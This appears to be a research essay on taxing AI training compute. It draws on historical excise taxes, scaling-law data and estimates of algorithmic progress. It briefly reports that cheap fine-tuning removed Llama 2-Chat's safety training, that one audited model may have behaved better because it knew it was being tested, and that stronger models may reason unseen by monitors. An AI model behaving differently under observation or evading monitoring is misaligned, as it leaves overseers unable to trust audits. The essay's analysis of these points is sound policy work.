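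The rate did change who could stay in business. At the assumed pace of seven batches a week, the £54 licence came to about 16 shillings per gallon of spirits, far more than legal whisky sold for. Anyone who distilled slowly to make better whisky had to speed up, close or work illegally. According to Middleton, fewer than a dozen Lowland firms could afford the fast equipment.

Fast distilling wasted grain and spoiled the whisky. The Fife stills used about 50% more malt than they would have needed if they had aimed for quality. Drinkers paid nearly twice as much for illegal whisky. Much of it came from the Highlands, where the licence cost no more than £9 per gallon of still in 1797. Highland distillers could not legally sell in the Lowlands, but John Stein, a large Lowland distiller, complained that their whisky had flooded his market.

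In 1799 a House of Commons committee proposed a compromise. Each distiller would pay a licence fee in advance, excise officers would measure the distillery's actual output, and the two sides would settle the difference at the end of the year. That year Parliament put a duty of about 4s 10d on each gallon of spirits made for domestic sale, and according to Glen about 30% of distillers soon gave up. Accounts differ on when the still licence finally ended. Buchanan, in *Inquiry into the Taxation and Commercial Policy of Great Britain*, dates the complete change in the law to 1814, Middleton gives 1815, and Glen's dates run from 1799 to 1817. Taxing output did not end the illegal trade, because the rates stayed high. Parliament cut the duty to about 2s 4d in 1823, and the number of licensed distilleries rose from 111 to 245 in two years.

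An annual charge on AI chips would be the closest modern equivalent of the still licence, because it would give owners a reason to run each chip around the clock. A training-compute tax applies to use, so running chips faster would not reduce the bill. But it would resemble the Scottish licence in two ways. Developers can get more capability from each operation, as distillers got more spirits from each gallon of still capacity. If the government raises the rate to keep up with the most efficient developers, those with older methods will pay the most for a given level of danger. And a developer who has paid the tax on training can use the model as much as it likes without paying more tax, as a licensed distiller could run another batch.

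### Raising money and reducing risk

All three taxes existed mainly to raise money. When a household bricked up a window, the government lost revenue, the household lost daylight and nobody gained. With a tax on training compute, the government may want people to respond by running smaller training runs. Avoidance defeats a corrective tax when it shrinks the tax base without reducing the danger. The older taxes show how easily people could reduce what was taxed without reducing what it stood for. A car with a narrow bore could be just as powerful, and a smaller still could make more whisky.

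Of the three taxes, the still licence comes closest to a failed corrective tax, because many people at the time thought that spirits did harm. Parish ministers in the 1790s, whose reports Glen draws on, blamed cheap whisky for poverty and ruined health. The minister of Kirkcaldy, in Fife, complained that overworked stills had made whisky cheap, plentiful and noxious, and asked Parliament to tax spirits heavily and beer not at all. A tax on each gallon of spirits would have made drinking more expensive, but the licence encouraged distillers to make as much as they could.

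Distillers also resembled AI developers more than householders did. They were few, some were rich, and their tax bills were large enough to justify serious engineering. Within two years of the 1786 Act, Parliament was raising the licence fee to account for faster distilling. Car manufacturers took longer to adapt, although they too were firms with engineers. A tax office might have to revise a compute tax every year or two to keep it in line with danger.

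Governments tend to be slower to give up a tax when they need the money. Oates and Schwab attribute the long life of the window tax partly to the cost of Britain's wars, which made it hard for governments to give up any tax. By 1710 people across England were already blocking up windows to avoid the tax, but in 1797 Parliament tripled the rates to help pay for the war with France. A compute tax could also last too long if a government came to depend on the revenue.

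## How closely training compute tracks dangerous capability

A tax on training compute can price danger only if larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models. This requires that more compute makes models more capable in general, that general capability brings the specific abilities that could contribute to mass harm, and that those abilities raise expected harm despite safeguards, access limits and security. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute in regulation but call it a "crude proxy" for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

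### From compute to general capability

A model's pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token in a text. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably as compute grows, following a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic axes. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. A simple version is L = A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted to data. If α is 0.05, close to an early estimate that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Developers could therefore use small runs to forecast the loss of a huge one.

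Loss doesn't directly measure ability, so testing how closely compute tracks capability requires a separate measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out a statistical method that can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The method doesn't assume that capability rises with compute, so a correlation between the two isn't built in. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

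Methods improve so quickly that a fair comparison needs models of about the same age. Frontier developers rarely publish their training compute, but the makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish the number of weights and training tokens. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives a rough estimate of training compute. The table gives these estimates for thirteen open models from April to July 2024, with scores that Epoch AI has published.

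| Model | Developer | Pretraining compute (10^24 operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | 0.08 | 117.3 |
| Phi-3-small | Microsoft | 0.2 | 122.3 |
| Falcon 2 11B | Technology Innovation Institute | 0.3 | 108.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | Microsoft | 0.4 | 121.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 0.4 | 119.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | Meta | 0.7 | 116.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | 0.7 | 115.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0 | 125.5 |
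| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 2.1 | 122.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 3.0 | 125.3 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 6.3 | 119.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Meta | 6.3 | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 38 | 127.7 |

DeepSeek-V2 uses only about a tenth of its weights for any one token, so its figure counts only those.

The best-fitting line rises by about 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and its R² is 0.34. Models typically fall 4 or 5 points above or below the line, about the same as the difference it predicts for a tenfold change in compute. The result also depends heavily on individual models. Without Llama 3.1-405B the R² falls to 0.20, and without Falcon 2 it rises to 0.37. A commenter on the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* found a similar problem in an estimate of algorithmic progress, which relied on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought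 to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

Some of the scatter is noise in the index. Epoch AI's range for Llama 3-70B runs from 94 to 125, so the true relationship is probably tighter than the measured 0.34. But the sample leaves out the closed frontier models that a tax would mostly fall on, and only one of its thirteen models was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

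Even if compute predicted index scores perfectly, that would not settle how the tax should rise with compute. A proportional tax is ten times as high for ten times the compute. In this sample, ten times the compute goes with about 4 more points on the index, so a proportional tax would be appropriate only if 4 more points meant ten times the expected harm. If they meant twice the harm, the tax on large models would be far too high relative to the tax on small ones.

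Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the classic scaling laws cover only pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A tax on all training compute would count the extra operations but could badly underprice them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that training after pretraining usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute.

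Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1% more for later stages. At the simplified rate of $1 per 10^18 operations, the later stages add $100,000 to a $10 million bill. Getting the same improvement from pretraining alone could have raised the bill to between $50 million and $200 million. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so its share of training compute has probably grown since 2024.

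### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 4 December 2026 he published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to a similar disclosure from OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many models used far less than 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The compute figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

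Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing synthetic data as well as for training. A tax on the final training run would not cover the experiments unless its rules counted them.

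The disclosure sets a ceiling for most of the models without giving a figure for each one. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that, given the disclosure, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26.

Nesov's revision shows how uncertain the public estimates were. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, the work of roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the disclosure he tried assuming a quarter as many operations and concluded that about 25,000 chips might have been enough. The chip estimate fell by only about half, partly because he now assumed that Anthropic had trained with more precise numbers, which take more computing work per operation.

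If every public estimate of compute were too high by the same factor, R² would not change but the tax rate would be wrong, as it would be if estimates of harm were uniformly inflated. For example, if an economist divided a model's expected harm by four times as many operations as its developer used, the tax rate per operation and the revenue would both be a quarter of the right level.

If the compute estimates were too high for only one developer, its models would look less efficient than they are. On the 2024 line, a fourfold error corresponds to about 2.5 index points, which is less than the ordinary scatter, so it might barely affect a regression. But the same error would raise the developer's tax bill from $75 million to $300 million.

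A third kind of error could make compute look like a better proxy than it is. Outsiders who can't see a training run often infer its compute from other evidence, and Nesov worked partly from the profit margins that Anthropic would need when selling access to its models. Better models usually cost more, so an estimate based on prices already reflects quality to some degree, and regressing quality on it would be partly circular. Regressions that rely on public estimates for closed models are therefore weak evidence, even when they fit well. The open models in the table avoid this problem because their developers published the inputs, but they provide little evidence about the frontier.

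The disclosure also matters for laws that use 10^26 operations as a threshold, such as California's SB 53, because a developer could have some of the strongest models in the world and still not be covered. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心.

### From general capability to dangerous capability

Many useful skills are also dangerous. A model that is good at finding software bugs can help an attacker as well as a defender, so Heim and Koessler expect risk to rise with general capability. Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, even when they can predict the loss. She notes that some risks do grow with size, including toxic text and the leaking of private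 data, but they appear in models far below the legal thresholds.

Developers can also change a model's dangerous abilities while keeping its training compute almost constant. In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on tests of this knowledge, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. A tax on training compute would have been about the same for the filtered and unfiltered models. The models were small, though, and the study tested knowledge that might help with a biological attack, not the ability to carry one out.

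The evidence on cyberattacks is harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6, had "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities". Todd thinks an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. *over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research but wouldn't publish the details, and suggests that more compute also played a part. If compute was responsible, the tax would have priced some of the danger in advance, but if a research discovery was responsible, the tax on Mythos might have been little higher than on a much weaker model. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth, and they would need to know before setting a rate.

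### From dangerous capability to expected harm

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 operations, and both models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. One developer runs the model on its own servers, blocks suspicious requests and guards the weights against theft. The other publishes the weights. For illustration, say the first model adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and the second adds a chance of one in 100,000. The expected harm is then $1 million from the first model and $100 million from the second. At the simplified rate both developers owe $100 million, which matches the expected harm from the second model but is 100 times too high for the first.

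People can also remove a model's safeguards after its developer has paid the tax. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training, on a single chip, to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model's risk can therefore change a great deal with very little added to its cumulative training compute.

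More compute may make models less misaligned, which would reduce one source of danger. Kaplan published the results of automated audits of four Claude models from the same generation, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan thinks that models with stronger pretraining learn more general lessons from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. OpenAI worries that a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Whether more compute raises or lowers the risk of losing control is therefore in dispute, at least for models of the same generation.

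Wider use, however, gives compute some connection with harm even when a model has no special skill in biology or hacking. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more often and to rely on them more, which would make a failure more harmful.

Compute can be a poor proxy for harm even if each link in the chain between them is fairly strong. Suppose compute accounts for half of the variation in general capability, general capability for half of the variation in dangerous capability, and dangerous capability for half of the variation in expected harm. If the relationships are linear and the errors at each step are unrelated, the R² between compute and harm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Jacobsen and colleagues' result implies that a compute tax would then achieve only about an eighth of the extra gain that an ideal tax offers over a flat fee per model. The one-half figures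 are invented, and compute could also affect harm by other routes, such as wider use.

### Selecting models and setting a price

Much of the argument about compute concerns regulation, mainly whether regulators can use compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny. Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that governments hadn't justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that no model in use at the time met the American threshold. Her best-known examples are of small models beating large ones, as when Llama 3-8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon-180B, with 180 billion.

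That example is weaker than it looks, because the number of weights in a model does not determine its training compute. Meta trained Llama 3-8B on about four times as many tokens as the larger model, so the larger model used only about five times as much compute despite having more than twenty times as many weights. Llama 3-8B also came out seven months later. Still, it scored 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index with a fifth of the compute, and the tax on it would have been a fifth as much.

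Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They want compute to be an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safety measures a developer must take. They also consider compute hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. Whether compute is hard to game depends less on the two-stage process than on the state of the art, and there Kaplan's disclosure supports Hooker's view.

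Later defences of compute thresholds have been modest. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that some of the criticism is reasonable and argues mainly that thresholds are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute mainly as an initial metric. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats Hooker's warning and adds that distillation and heavy computation during use can produce strong results from models below a threshold.

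A fixed compute threshold may also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In November 2026, a report for California recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout development, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The exact compute threshold would matter less if standards covered every company.

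Compute has to track danger more closely when it is used to set a tax than when it is used to choose which models to test. A testing threshold has to catch most of the dangerous models, but it can also catch harmless ones as long as testing is affordable. In the earlier four-model example, a regulator could test every model that used two or more units of compute. These would include the two most dangerous models and the much safer three-unit model, which the regulator could clear if the tests were good enough. The tax would overcharge the developer of that safer model.

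Compute works fairly well as a filter, which has to separate models that are far apart, such as a hobbyist's project and a frontier system. A tax on frontier developers has to distinguish between models within a few multiples of each other. Of the five models in the 2024 table that used between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, DeepSeek-V2 used the least and scored highest, while Llama 3-70B tied for the most and scored lowest. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could be partly chance, but the data in that range would not help a tax office set a rate.

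One advantage of a proportional tax with no exemption is that it also applies to models below the threshold. If a strong model uses 8 × 10^25 operations, a rule that starts at 10^26 does not cover it, while the tax would still collect $80 million. That amount might be far from the expected harm, but it would give the developer some reason to consider the cost of a larger run.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capabilities are a better proxy for risk than training compute, but direct estimates of risk remain highly unreliable. Regulators can use capability tests without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe, but setting a corrective tax requires that value, whatever is taxed.

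Heim and Koessler would let regulators impose precautions based on compute, provided the regulators could lift any that later proved unnecessary. A tax could work similarly, as a deposit that the developer pays before training according to compute. The government would refund part of it if tests and safeguards justified a lower estimate of the expected harm. Compute would then set only the provisional charge, and the accuracy of the final charge would depend on the tests.

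## How better algorithms shrink the tax base

Kaplan credits better algorithms for Anthropic's progress below 10^26 operations. Such algorithms also erode a tax on operations, because each year a developer can train an equally dangerous model with less compute and so pay less tax on it.

### How fast the bill falls

If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year and the tax rate per operation stays the same, the tax on a model with that capability falls from T today to T / a^n after n years. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, T is $100 million at the simplified rate of $1 per 10^18 operations.

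| Years from now | Bill if a = 2 ($m) | Bill if a = 3 ($m) | Bill if a = 6 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 2 | 25 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

If the model's expected harm is still $100 million in the third year, the tax at a = 6 is less than half a cent per dollar of harm.

Cheaper chips don't erode a tax per operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year, which lowers a developer's costs but not the number of operations it uses. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would both erode a tax on computing expenditure, and at a = 3 the tax due for a fixed capability would shrink almost fourfold a year.

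The formula applies to one level of capability, not to the tax's total revenue. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The biggest tax bills could therefore keep rising while the bill for any given level of danger fell sharply, and a finance ministry watching its revenue might think the tax was working well.

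### Estimates of the factor

Until late 2025 the usual estimate of a was about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper that Ho led. The paper also tested whether progress had sped up, by comparing the pace before and after various cutoff years. Only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference. The authors found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

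Ho and colleagues returned to the question in December 2025 with their scale of model capability. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise in b using the old methods, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

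The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress. A tax on operations would not apply to that share.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family implies a yearly factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. After two years, a $100 million bill would still be $100 million at the low end of that range but only $40,000 at the high end. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large runs equally, because Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this.

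The central estimate was higher, about ninefold a year, for the models with the most efficient methods than for those with the highest scores. The higher estimate is probably the better guide for a developer who wants to reach an old capability cheaply, since that developer can choose the most efficient method available.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) examined where the gains come from. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data or the reverse. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than their losses, because the training data varied.

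Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, and would have incurred $10 in tax at the simplified rate. They doubt that their results carry over directly to large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps them more. Better model designs mattered at the frontier mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

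Other evidence suggests that small experiments can miss most of a gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses tests comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives about 91 times. An efficiency factor measured on small runs may therefore be far too low for large ones, so Patel and Han's 1.9 is weak evidence against the sixfold estimate.

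### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support a proposal for common limits on them. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

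A sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that a is seven times as high. Loss falls when a developer improves its methods or uses more operations, but only better methods erode the tax. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the two effects.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that both research and computing power explain the fall in loss. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of spare computing power almost at once. If so, the tax would have covered the part of the fall that came from extra computing power, and the new pace might not last. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

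*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, summarises METR's own cautions. The acceleration could be from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the analyst fits the lines. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data.

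Loss also doesn't reflect gains from later training, as with GPT-4o and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. thezvi also notes that OpenAI measured loss on only a small amount of text, and that companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss scores.

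The same gap appears among models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for closed models. If it does, efficiency estimates based only on pretraining leave out a large part of what shrinks the tax base.

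None of this gives a new value of a for 2026. Six is still the best central estimate for language models. Anthropic's record makes a value as low as 2 look doubtful for frontier models, but we can't tell from the loss data whether the true figure is now 5 or 15.

### Leaders and followers

Better algorithms let a leading developer reach a capability that nobody had before, using the same compute as last year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Better algorithms also let followers match the leaders' existing capabilities with a small fraction of the compute the leaders used.

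Like Llama 3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini outscored Falcon-180B seven months after Falcon's release. It scored 117 to Falcon's 111 on Epoch AI's index and used roughly a fiftieth of the training compute. At the simplified rate, Falcon's developer would have owed almost $4 million in tax and Microsoft about $80,000. This is an extreme pair because Falcon-180B was inefficient for its time. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores also overlap.

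Suppose that a is 6 and a leader uses 10^26 operations every year. By the third year, its run achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^28 operations with the original methods, but the leader still pays $100 million. A follower who wants only the original capability pays about $500,000. The tax undercharges both by a factor of 216, but the leader must still weigh a $100 million bill before it starts, and a larger run would raise that bill. The follower's bill is too small to change any decision, or zero if the tax has a threshold.

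How much that matters depends on the type of danger. The commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal thought that a company repeating what others have done adds little risk. If so, the follower's tiny tax bill is about right, and the problem is that the leader was taxed too little. Society may also have had time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the leader's model could find.

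For misuse, though, each additional developer adds risk. backslashN raised a similar worry based on Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A, a plan for international control of AI, assumed that governments could safely let better algorithms become public because they would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. But if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, backslashN wrote, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, or may be already.

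### Raising the rate to keep pace

The obvious fix is to raise the tax rate per operation by a factor of *a* each year, much as governments adjust tax brackets for inflation. After *n* years, a fixed capability would need *a^n* times fewer operations, each taxed *a^n* times as heavily, so the tax bill would stay at $100 million.

The closest real example is Anthropic's request to lower the regulatory threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. A tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress if a is 6, and about 25 months if a is 3. A government that lowered its threshold once would soon have to lower it again.

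Someone would also have to measure *a*. Epoch AI already tracks the gains in *AI software progress*, but developers know much more about their own training runs. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a company would naturally calculate its gain by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model.

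Davidson's invented example shows that even a developer's own data can give two estimates of how much its algorithms improved. The developer trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. But the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations might match the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The tax office would want something closer to the second number, because it needs to know how little compute new methods take to reach an old capability. Developers would prefer whichever calculation gave the lower tax.

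A single index would also apply the same adjustment to developers that differ in efficiency. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their training data. If so, an index set to the industry average would charge Anthropic too little for a given capability and its rivals too much, as the still licence did with fast and slow distillers.

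Errors in the index compound. The table shows the bill after three years for the capability that started at $100 million.

| True yearly factor | No indexing ($m) | Rate rises threefold a year ($m) | Rate rises sixfold a year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 100 | 800 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 100 |

Official estimates of algorithmic progress tend to arrive late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, took its range for algorithmic efficiency gains, two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. In simulations, a faster method from Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the tests where the speed hadn't changed.

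Even a perfect index would lag if the government updated it only once a year. If a = 6, a run in late December would owe about a sixth of the tax that a run producing the same capability owed in early January, and developers would hurry to finish large runs before the next increase. The lag may grow. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

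The rising rate would also apply to models that pose no new danger. If the tax rose sixfold a year, it would reach $216 per 10^18 operations after three years. A weather service that trained a forecasting model with 10^24 operations would owe $1 million at the start and $216 million for training the same model three years later. The estimates of a come from language models, and weather models may not have improved as quickly. A company that used three-year-old methods to train a language model with 10^26 operations would owe $21.6 billion, although the model would be no more capable than one taxed $100 million at the start.

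Some developers can't adopt the better methods. If much of the gain comes from data, as Patel and Han found at small scale, a team building a model for a language with little written text may have no improved dataset to train on. The tax office could set a separate index for each field, or exempt models it considers harmless, but it would then have to judge how dangerous each kind of model is, which counting operations was supposed to avoid.

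A government could set the index low and accept some erosion of the tax. If the rate rose threefold a year, the weather service would owe $27 million after three years instead of $216 million. But if the true factor for language models were 6, the tax on a fixed capability would still lose seven-eighths of its value over those three years.

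## Whether the tax would speed up compute-saving research

A tax on operations would give developers a new reason to find methods that use fewer of them. If they responded strongly, the tax base would shrink faster. An index that raises the rate each year to keep up with algorithmic progress assumes that the tax doesn't affect the speed of that progress.

### Expensive inputs and invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. The best measurements of it come from energy, because oil prices jumped in the 1970s and economists could track the inventions that followed.

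David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how energy prices affected the share of patents that went to energy technologies, such as solar power and waste heat recovery. After allowing for the quality of the knowledge inventors could build on, Popp found that a 10% rise in energy prices raised that share by about 3.5% in the long run. More than half of the effect came within five years.

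In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins looked instead at products, using air conditioners and gas water heaters on sale in the United States between 1958 and 1993. Rising energy prices explained roughly a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains in the last two decades of that period. Energy prices didn't seem to affect the overall pace of innovation, but they seemed to affect its direction for some products.

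If compute followed Popp's pattern, a tax that doubled its price would eventually increase compute-saving research by about 28%. If progress rose in proportion, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would become almost tenfold. These estimates are probably too high for AI, because developers already devote much of their research to efficiency and have less effort left to redirect than a maker of air conditioners in 1972, which had many engineers working on other things.

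### What a saving is worth after the tax

Later work on directed technical change, much of it by the economist Daron Acemoglu, adds an opposing effect. A higher price makes each saved unit worth more, but firms also buy fewer units, so there is less to save on. A method that cuts the operations needed by 10% saves about 10% of the developer's compute bill, including the tax. The tax therefore strengthens the incentive to develop such methods only if it raises that bill.

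The table shows a developer whose training run costs $200 million before a tax doubles the price of compute.

| Response to the tax | Bill including tax ($m) | Value of a 10% saving ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 200 | 20 |
| Keeps the run the same size | 400 | 40 |
| Halves the run | 200 | 20 |
| Cuts the run to a quarter | 100 | 10 |

On Epoch AI's scale, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. If every point were worth a fixed sum to a developer, it would halve its training run if the price of compute doubled. It would then spend the same amount on compute, so the tax wouldn't change its incentive to save compute. A developer racing a rival would probably cut its run by less, because it can lose customers by falling behind. So the tax would probably encourage some extra efficiency research, but less than one might expect from the rise in price.

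### Paying tax on the experiments

Finding a better method also takes compute, and the final training run is only the last step, as Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A tax on final runs alone would therefore reward efficiency research without making it more expensive, while a tax on all training operations would reward that research but also raise its cost.

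In the past, the tax would have added very little to the cost of this research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations the papers that introduced them used. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations, so the tax would be $40 at the simplified rate of $1 per 10^18. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, and about half took no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model.

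Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The compute requirements are also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 operations, or $1 million in tax. That is still small compared with the $100 million tax bill for a large run, so for methods that researchers can find in small experiments, the tax would add far more to the reward for finding them than to the cost.

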